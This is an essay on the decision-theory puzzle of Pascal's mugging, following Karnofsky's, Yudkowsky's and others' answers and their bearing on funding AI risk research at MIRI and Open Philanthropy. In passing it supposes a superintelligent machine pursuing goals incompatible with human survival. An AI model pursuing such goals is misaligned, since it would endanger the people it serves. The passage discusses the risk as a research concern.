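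One common reply is that the mugger might just as easily kill people because one pays, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky answered in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that nothing forces them to balance exactly. The mugger's promise is at least slight evidence that paying would save lives, and with so many lives at stake, even the slightest imbalance determines whether one should pay.

People later applied the phrase to any charitable appeal with high stakes, and Yudkowsky came to regret coining it. High stakes do not make a probability low. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares the case for reducing existential risks with the case for voting, which few people would call a mugging. Ordinary large numbers do not cause the problem either. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the mugger offers 10^18 days of happy life, and Yudkowsky was willing to give such an offer a probability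 below one in 10^18. Even an offer to save a googol (10^100) lives causes no problem if the mugger's story takes more than 332 bits to specify, as it well might. But for an offer to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the story would have to take about a googol bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80.

Karnofsky used "Pascal's mugging" more broadly, for any extravagant claim with little or no evidence behind it. His answer could therefore be good advice about such claims without solving Yudkowsky's problem.

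### Testing Karnofsky's first answer

In the 2011 essay on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky imagined someone who demands $10 and threatens to harm one person, 100 people or 3↑↑↑3 people. He thought the threat should carry less weight the more people it involved, because ordinary experience makes the larger threats less plausible. His model gives this result as long as the estimate's error grows with the size of the claim, since a mugger who names a larger number then weakens his own case.

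If the error stays at a million however large the claim, the adjusted value is about a trillionth of the claim, and a trillionth of 3↑↑↑3 is still unimaginably large. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of GiveWell's November 2011 post thought that the model's result depended heavily on the growing error, and found it bizarre that a huge estimate should always have the same chance of being completely wrong. The commenter also doubted that a bell curve was the right shape. A mugger either has his powers or lacks them, so the value of paying him should cluster around two points, whereas Karnofsky's error makes a value of twice the estimate as likely as zero. Karnofsky had already answered a similar objection by saying that his model described errors in an expected value. Anyone judging such a claim has to guess its probability, and a wild guess can make the expected value very wrong.

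The answer also requires a thin-tailed prior. Carl Shulman argued on LessWrong that a complexity penalty produces a fat tail, because laws of physics that allow enormous payoffs are hardly more complex than laws that allow only small ones. Being certain of a thin-tailed prior would then mean assuming the problem away. Another commenter suggested that even a one-in-10,000 chance that a fat-tailed prior is correct would bring the problem back. If an impact 100 times as large is only ten times as rare, the adjusted value grows roughly with the square root of the claimed value, even under Karnofsky's rule for the error, so a mugger can always name a large enough number. Karnofsky told Shulman that many people did not share Shulman's prior, but granted that it was unresolved whether his own analysis decisively refuted the mugging.

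Yudkowsky raised a different objection in a 2011 comment on the essay. In Karnofsky's chart where an estimate of 10 becomes 5, the adjusted value is five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the estimate. Yudkowsky thought that when the prior and the estimate disagree this much, one should suspect a mistake in one of them rather than split the difference.

### An unshakeable prior

Yudkowsky developed this suspicion in *Pascal's Muggle*. He discusses a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson and does not mention Karnofsky, but the opening story is relevant to any prior that makes large impacts almost impossible.

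A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The target refuses, since he puts the probability of ever being able to help so many people at about one in a googolplex. He still refuses after the mugger tears a hole in the sky. The target would need something like a googol bits of evidence to overcome that prior, far more than human senses can deliver, and the chance that his brain had malfunctioned and produced the scene would always be greater than one in a googolplex.

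A few days later a colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people. Since people alive today could prevent that future by destroying themselves, the target has to reject the equations as well. Shulman had made much the same objection to Karnofsky's prior in his doomsday argument.

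### The leverage penalty

Hanson's reason for scepticism, which does not rest on the size of the payoff alone, is that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of very many. This leads to a leverage penalty, which lowers the prior probability of being in such a position in proportion to the number of people affected.

In Yudkowsky's version of the reasoning, at most ten people can share responsibility for any event, and at most ten events can settle a person's fate, so each person's fate depends on at most 100 deciders. Someone who decides the fate of X people is one of the deciders for each of them. At most 100 in every X people can therefore have that role, and a person picked at random has at most a 100/X chance of having it.

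He applied this to humanity's situation. About 10^11 people have ever lived, and if things go well the reachable universe might hold around 10^80 centuries of life. The prior probability of being one of the few who live early enough to affect all of that is around 10^-68. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, and 2^226 is about 10^68, so about 226 bits are enough to overcome that prior. Human eyes send the brain around a megabit per second. If only people on Earth have the experiences these signals produce, someone can tell that they are on Earth by looking around a room. Being among the roughly 10,000 people who contribute most to securing the future would be a further one-in-ten-million coincidence, which would take about 23 more bits to overcome.

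This calculation takes the evidence at face value. Yudkowsky made the same point on LessWrong about 10^50 future lives, which require 166 bits of evidence. A commenter replied that 166 completely independent bits is a lot for a novel argument. Yudkowsky granted that the prior becomes impossible to overcome once one allows for delusion, because people have hallucinated less likely things. But he objected to taking a tiny prior literally while doubting all the evidence against it.

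If the mugger claims that 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, no evidence can overcome the prior, but the target may still have reason to pay. Suppose the number of lives is N and the hole in the sky is a billion times as likely if the mugger is honest. The probability that he is honest then rises from 1/N to a billion/N, and multiplying by N lives gives an expected value of a billion lives. Because N cancels out, the mugger can raise the expected value only by producing better evidence, not by naming a larger number.

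The leverage penalty is not enough by itself. Before the mugger has shown any evidence, a 1/N chance of saving N lives is worth one life in expectation. That is a good bargain for five dollars, and Yudkowsky imagines a target who haggles the price down to a penny. The total expected value across possible offers also fails to converge, because each of infinitely many offers adds one life. Adding a complexity penalty makes the total finite, because each offer then adds only a fraction of a life, which shrinks as the offer gets more complex.

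Yudkowsky was still uneasy about a person who hands over five dollars while believing that the chance of doing any good is a billion in 3↑↑↑3. If the sky really opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong. Someone with well-calibrated beliefs should almost never see strong evidence for a specific claim they had given a probability of 10^-100, so if they do, they should re-examine both the evidence and the prior.

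The mugger in Yudkowsky's dialogue argues that if seeing the sky open would change Yudkowsky's mind, then imagining it should already raise the probability. Yudkowsky refuses to raise it and admits that this is inconsistent. He argues that people cannot work out everything their assumptions imply. A mathematician, for example, may give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then 90% after seeing a helpful lemma. In his view, only real evidence entitles someone to revise a prior in this way. He called the combined penalties his best current idea and the problem "semi-open", which he later changed to "wide-open".

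### Karnofsky's later answers

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky discussed the mugging on LessWrong, in the comments on *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). Karnofsky agreed with the title and said that his adjustment defeats only a charity that relies on the size of the stakes without making a strong case for its impact. He suspected that many readers thought appealing to the stakes was enough. Yudkowsky, who also rejected that appeal, asked who these people were. He thought that anyone who argues that a probability can be as tiny as you like has stopped responding to evidence.

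In the same discussion Karnofsky gave his example of a random number between 1 and 10^100, where a single report of the number overturns a tiny prior. The example answers Yudkowsky's story for numbers like 10^100, because the report has at most about a hundred digits and carries about 332 bits. It does not extend to a googolplex, because most whole numbers up to a googolplex have about a googol digits, too many for anyone ever to read out.

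In 2014 Karnofsky identified a reasoning step that makes people vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. Someone feels too unsure about a claim to give it a probability below one in a million, so they use one in a million. If the claim is that a donation will save 10^50 lives, the donation then seems to save 10^44 lives in expectation. Their uncertainty about the claim has led them to be certain that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. Karnofsky thought that a person can give a claim a very low probability while having little confidence in that figure and remaining open to new evidence.

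Karnofsky wanted to be someone who would pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but would refuse the same deal from a stranger on the street. The reliable offer saves ten lives in expectation. The stranger's offer produces an estimate so vague that it gives him almost no information, so even a modest prior, such as the belief that giving money to strangers is rarely a good idea, is enough reason to refuse. He therefore saw no need to give the stranger's claim an infinitesimal prior.

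Karnofsky's formal version of this argument used medians, and an invented example shows how much that matters. In the example, every action does at least one unit of good, and the mugger's claim rules out values above some maximum but otherwise leaves the prior unchanged.

| How much rarer an impact ten times as large is | Median value | Mean value, maximum 10^49 | Mean value, maximum a googolplex |
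|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 2 | 113 | about 2 × 10^100 |
| About 3 times | 4 | about 3 × 10^24 | the square root of a googolplex |

The median stays ordinary in every row of the table, but the mean does so only in the first, where probability falls quickly as impacts get larger. The prior in that row gives values above 10^49 a probability of 10^-98. Karnofsky's answer therefore still works with means instead of medians only if the prior makes enormous values extremely improbable, although nobody has to assign that probability to the mugger's claim. A complexity penalty alone gives a fatter tail than any row of the table.

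He had another argument that does not depend on the median: the alternatives may also affect a vast future. Vaccinating children in Africa, in Shulman's example, might slightly improve humanity's chances of survival. If so, focused work on existential risks might be a billion times as cost-effective as the vaccinations, but probably not 10^20 times. Another participant in the 2013 discussion applied the idea to the mugger. The mugger has to be right both that huge payoffs are possible and that paying him is more likely to produce them than any other use of the money. Ordinary evidence easily counts against the second claim, even though it cannot rule out the first. This is a good reason to keep the five dollars, but it does not make the expected values converge.

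### Other ways out

A 2017 LessWrong reply to *Pascal's Muggle* called the leverage penalty a crude hack that alters beliefs to prevent bad decisions, and argued for changing the decision rule instead. The reply pointed out that robbers carry guns rather than bananas because people hand money to robbers with guns, and argued that someone who pays for words alone will likewise attract liars. Paying a mugger who has first opened the sky would create no such incentive, since a fraud couldn't do that. A critic in the comments answered that attracting liars does only ordinary harm, which even a tiny probability of saving a googolplex lives outweighs unless there is a leverage penalty.

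The charge of motivated reasoning also applies to any prior chosen because it blocks the mugger. One defender of such priors compared them with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. If every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely in advance, we can learn nothing about the next toss from 99 heads in a row. Learning from experience therefore requires some assumption that experience cannot justify. A sceptic pointed out that many other assumptions would also allow learning, so usefulness alone is a weak reason to adopt this one.

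Others limit the values instead of the probabilities. Under a bounded utility function, value keeps rising with the number of lives but never passes a ceiling, so a one-in-a-trillion chance is never worth more than a trillionth of the maximum. Participants in the 2013 discussion tried the function 1 − 1/n², where n is the number of people living good lives. Ten such people for certain score 0.99. A 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3 such people and a 10% chance of none scores only 0.9, so the certain ten rank higher. A different function could make this result less extreme, but under any ceiling, additional lives eventually count for almost nothing. Karnofsky thought a bound might be appropriate, but it would not explain why he would accept the reliable 10/N chance for any N.

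The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that such trade-offs are hard to escape. In their example, someone holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life and is offered a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the holder has less than one chance in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 years. Someone who dislikes that result must either refuse one of the trades, giving up a vast gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or accept that each ticket can be better than the one before it while the last is worse than the first. Karnofsky's adjustment does not help, because the probabilities are known exactly and there is no estimation error to correct.

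Ignoring very small probabilities means refusing a trade at some point, and it is hard to say where. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, a LessWrong post of October 2025, noted that people have debated how to respond to muggings far more than they have debated principled thresholds for value or probability. Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how someone describes it. If they divide a one-in-1,000 danger into a million separate ways it could happen, each with a probability of one in a billion, a threshold of one in a million would dismiss every one of them.

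*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2022) comes closest to Karnofsky's approach. In this dialogue, which continues Bostrom's story, Pascal plans for the mistakes he may make when he next meets a mugger. In the simplest version, half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and the other half a 10^-20 chance. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so his best estimate for any mugger is about 5 × 10^-17. The mugger asks Pascal how likely he thinks it is that the mugger is honest, then offers enough days of life to make the deal look 50% better than keeping the wallet. If Pascal guesses 10^-16, the offer is really worth about three quarters of the wallet, and he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10^-20, the mugger must promise 10,000 times as many days, and the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets.

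Pascal should thus turn down the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest. In a more realistic model where Pascal can partly tell muggers apart, Russell found that planning for error justifies only a finite discount, so Pascal should always accept a large enough offer. This result differs from Karnofsky's because the error concerns the mugger's honesty and does not grow with the number of days he promises.

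Russell thought the exercise was more useful for a practical problem, and cited Karnofsky's 2011 essay on it. Donors comparing mosquito nets with a speculative project don't face a mugger who can keep raising the payoff until they agree. But they do have to estimate small probabilities, and they may well overestimate them. If someone is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the guesses for a true probability of 10^-15 might be 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14, which average 3.7 × 10^-15. Russell concluded that donors should plan to discount such estimates, though a surprisingly low estimate may need raising.

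## What the argument implies for giving to reduce AI risk

Karnofsky often heard the "any imaginable probability of success" argument from supporters of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, feared that the first machine far more intelligent than people would pursue goals incompatible with human survival. It wanted to work out in advance how to give such a machine safe goals.

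Some supporters could instead cite Anna Salamon of the Institute, who estimated at the 2009 Singularity Summit that research on AI risk saves eight lives per dollar in expectation, counting only people already alive. That is about 12 cents a life, at a time when GiveWell was looking for health charities that could save one for under $1,000. The talk led at least one LessWrong commenter to donate, and Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed its effect in a recorded conversation. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, recalled that Salamon had tried different inputs and found that the answers stayed within a factor of ten, but said that she no longer considered the argument robust. In Karnofsky's model, an estimate gets more weight when independent checks support it, and varying the inputs of one calculation does not provide such checks.

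### Asteroids and all-or-nothing bets

The LessWrong critic who argued in 2013 that adjustment does not defeat such giving began with a better understood danger, asteroid impacts. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in a given century is about one in a million. If such an impact would kill everyone, removing the risk for a century saves about 10,000 present lives in expectation, along with a millionth of the value of humanity's future. Surveys that ruled out an imminent impact had cost about $100 million, so each $10,000 saved roughly one present life in expectation and a ten-billionth of the value of humanity's future.

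Aid that saves a life for $1,000 saves ten for the same money. The surveys match that if the future is worth roughly ten times as much as everyone alive today, which is a modest assumption for anyone who values future generations at all. But this calculation favors the surveys, because it treats ruling out an impact as preventing one. A survey saves lives only if it finds an asteroid on course for Earth and someone can then deflect it. If deflection would work one time in ten, the future has to be worth about 100 times as much as everyone alive today for the surveys to match the aid.

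The critic assumed that AI risk research would achieve either what Salamon calculated or nothing. Even without counting future people, the research would then have a lower expected value than aid only if her estimate had less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The critic thought only an extreme prior could justify such a low probability.

This model leaves out the possibility of harm. If the research has a 1% chance of helping as much as Salamon estimated and a 1% chance of doing equal damage, its expected value is zero, however large the estimate is. The threshold also makes it easy to repeat a mistake Karnofsky identified in 2014, which is to treat uncertainty about a claim as a reason to give it some minimum probability.

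The critic also used a less extreme prior to show how a donor might overcome the long odds against finding an exceptional charity. Under this prior, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. A donor can quickly dismiss most charities because they are not attempting anything on that scale. The donor also doesn't have to identify the exceptional one. If it is among 100 candidates, picking one at random saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars in expectation, as many as the best charity in 1,000 might save.

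It is harder to say whether anyone can narrow the field that far without seeing results. In Karnofsky's experience, many past actions had looked enormously valuable in rough calculations, but few had delivered that value. The critic replied that a few failures prove little if each project had only a 10% chance of success. The chance that all such projects fail is about 35% for ten projects and about 0.5% for fifty. The strength of Karnofsky's objection therefore depends on how many comparable projects there have been, and neither side offered a count.

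### Aid and the long-run future

Beckstead, who later joined Karnofsky's staff, replied that Karnofsky had never meant to show that existential risk was a poor cause. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Beckstead read the argument as showing only that speculative calculations could not establish that work aimed directly at these risks was the best use of money. Like Shulman, Beckstead also thought the comparison with aid should include aid's own effects on the distant future.

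The critic had tried to estimate one such effect. If a poor country of 100 million people brings forward the colonisation of space by a month, each inhabitant accounts for about 25 milliseconds of that. Each year of delay loses about one in several billion of the galaxies humanity could reach. On these figures, a billion dollars of aid, which might save a million lives, does about as much for the future as cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. By the earlier estimate, the asteroid surveys cut that risk by one in a million for a tenth of the money, which makes them about ten million times as cost-effective.

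This calculation measures only speed. Aid may also make the world more stable, or speed up dangerous technology. If a billion dollars of aid cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion, the asteroid surveys would be only about 10,000 times as cost-effective by this measure. The critic thought it would be a major coincidence if saving lives in poor countries were also the best way of making humanity safer. Beckstead agreed that global health was probably not the best way to shape the far future, but did not find this obvious. Many other options lie between deflecting asteroids and saving lives, such as promoting economic growth or persuading powerful people to take the long-run future seriously.

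### Agreement on the principle

Karnofsky's 2013 reply to the critic said that an existential-risk charity must make a strong case for its own impact, a test both sides could accept. Karnofsky expected to disagree with the critic about how strong the case must be and whether MIRI had made it, but neither thought the standard was trivial or impossible to meet.

Yudkowsky rejected appeals to tiny probabilities for a practical reason. He thought some ways of reducing existential risk had at least a moderate chance of working and should receive money before any long shot. In the 2014 conversation, he described AI as a "mainline, greater than 50 percent chunk of probability". But a donation may have little chance of reducing a danger even when the danger is likely, so a donor who accepted Yudkowsky's view of AI still had to ask what the Institute would do with the money.

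### The case against the Singularity Institute

In June 2010, before Karnofsky wrote the essay, GiveWell published his view that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained why on LessWrong. He doubted that anyone could make an all-powerful machine safe by designing its goals correctly in advance. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that a design was safe, because he thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

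He also thought that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". A tool works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, then leaves the user to decide what to do. An "agent", by contrast, carries out the action it has scored highest. Karnofsky expected that a very intelligent machine could also work as a tool, and that people could use it to study the safety of agents. He thought the Institute might be making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging people to build agents. He thought it even more likely that its work would have no effect, since he put the odds at more than 90% that its distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove irrelevant.

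The rest of the post examined the organisation. The Institute had few impressive endorsements, and its staff seemed confident that they were more rational than others, without achievements to match. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, out of a budget of $541,080 that year. Karnofsky advised donors committed to reducing existential risk to put their money into a fund for later grants, because withholding it would give the Institute a reason to improve. He called the cause itself relatively promising and planned to investigate it.

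Karnofsky didn't need a formula for adjusting estimates to raise these objections. He looked at the charity from several angles, as he had recommended in 2011, and found problems from most of them. His doubts about safe design also challenged the assumption that the research could do no harm. Even a donor who ranked charities purely by expected value would have had to take those doubts seriously.

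Muehlhauser, who read a draft, thought the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not answered clearly in writing. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he listed recent improvements in its management. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had been unable to run the organisation well himself, but disputed the distinction between tools and agents. He argued that although a tool sounds safer, designing a very powerful one correctly is not much easier than designing an agent.

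### The 2014 conversation

By January 2014 Karnofsky was telling Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that existential risks were a great opportunity for donors and were badly underfunded. He was more critical of people who drew that conclusion directly from the size of the future. Several had referred him to Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, which argues that maximising expected value means minimising existential risk. Karnofsky objected that the essay does not address whether other donors have already funded the useful work. Yudkowsky agreed and said that even AI-risk research would run short of good uses for extra money at perhaps $10 million a year. In emails that MIRI (2014) published the next month, Karnofsky said that the way many LessWrong readers compared MIRI with a malaria charity had struck him as unreasonable, though he acknowledged that some supporters might have good reasons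 of their own.

They still disagreed about how well anyone can foresee the future. Karnofsky thought that people who tried to do good without a grand plan had a much better record than those who tried to plan the distant future. He compared economic and social progress to a great wave worth pushing along, and the risk that worried Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to one fish it carried. He said they might be right about the fish, but he did not share their confidence. Yudkowsky expected humanity's path to the stars to depend on events unlike anything happening today, so he did not think general progress guaranteed safety.

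Karnofsky also divided resources in the spirit of what he later called cluster thinking, giving closer to equal weight to worldviews that seemed about equally plausible. Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary lottery ticket that pays the buyer one dollar but has a one in 100,000 chance of costing someone else a million dollars. Each ticket does ten dollars of expected harm for one dollar of gain. People who weighted outcomes by probability alone would all buy tickets, and the losses would add up.

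Yudkowsky's example is a serious objection to ignoring the size of an outcome, but Karnofsky did not propose to do that in every case. He distinguished robust probabilities, such as the known odds of the lottery, from speculative ones, and was willing to let scale decide when he understood a situation well. The example shows why this distinction is necessary, but not how good the evidence must be before scale should count in full. Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky would answer a donor who preferred the local symphony to deworming and dismissed arguments about numbers of people. Karnofsky replied that he had seen Africa and that the case for deworming rested on far more data, but admitted that he could not formally prove where to draw the line.

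### Open Philanthropy's turn to AI

In September 2011, three weeks after the essay, GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a project to consider giving that did not fit its usual requirement of proven programmes. The project became Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said he had changed his views on AI risk, the effective altruism community and what makes an idea promising. He explained the changes in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

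Karnofsky changed his view on AI mostly because of evidence about experts. In 2012 he had assumed that specialists who ignored the Institute probably had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

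Karnofsky thought the message of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was very similar to the Institute's, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book. Instead it attracted wide and often favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the researchers he followed used his own argument about tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong hidden objections he had imagined did not exist. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and saw that agents might be easier to build than tools.

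Karnofsky did not immediately conclude that Open Philanthropy should give more, because the book's success might have attracted enough other donors to make further money less useful. During 2015 the organisation helped fund a Future of Life Institute research programme and commissioned a survey of the field, and Karnofsky came to expect transformative AI sooner than he had before. In 2016 he argued that the cause was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's shorter account, he had once seen AI risk as a "strange preoccupation" of effective altruists, but now thought they had been early to notice an important issue.

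### Whether Karnofsky changed his test

In one respect, Karnofsky applied his 2011 standard to better evidence. The experts' silence had been one of his main reasons for doubt, and he investigated it until he found a different explanation. His account of why he changed his mind does not rely on multiplying tiny probabilities by the size of the future. He had also found that leading staff at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute usually argued that their key scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

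His prior had changed as well. In 2011 he treated a conflict with common sense as a sign that an argument was probably wrong. By 2016 he thought that a simple, logical argument with uncomfortable conclusions deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw in it. Reading history, he was struck by how often thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham had used simple reasoning to reach conclusions that offended their contemporaries and now look right. Karnofsky considered whether this was because people remember the successful thinkers and forget the rest, and thought that did not fully explain the pattern. But he had not sampled past thinkers systematically, so his reading supports only a modest change in the prior.

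The new evidence was also more about the danger than about how much good a donation would do, which was the subject of the 2011 essay. Experts may agree that a problem is real without knowing how to solve it. Karnofsky acknowledged that it was far from settled whether the preparations would look worthwhile in retrospect. His sources were also not wholly independent. He shared a house with Beckstead, for example, though he thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind.

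Karnofsky still did not accept the argument he had attacked in 2011. In 2016 he still thought it unwise to act on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws. He also considered it reasonable for donors with little time to prefer GiveWell's top charities, and rejected the claim that this was irrational for anyone who cared about future generations. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024.

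Amodei's views in 2011 were in some ways far from his later career. In the comments on GiveWell's essay, he wrote that he did not expect ever to face "a meaningful practical choice" between a charity that reduces existential risk and one that relieves poverty. The existential risks he took seriously at the time were mainly asteroids and nuclear war. He thought the first was very improbable and the second was mostly a matter for politics, and he expected governments to do most of the useful work against biological weapons. Jonah Sinick replied that an advocacy group with a good record and a need for money could present donors with that choice.

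Amodei's reason was that people did not yet understand most of these dangers well enough to act. He thought that if they did, countering the dangers would be a very good bet regardless of the detailed calculations, and that until then a detailed model would probably be wrong. He did not mention AI, the field in which he later co-founded Anthropic.
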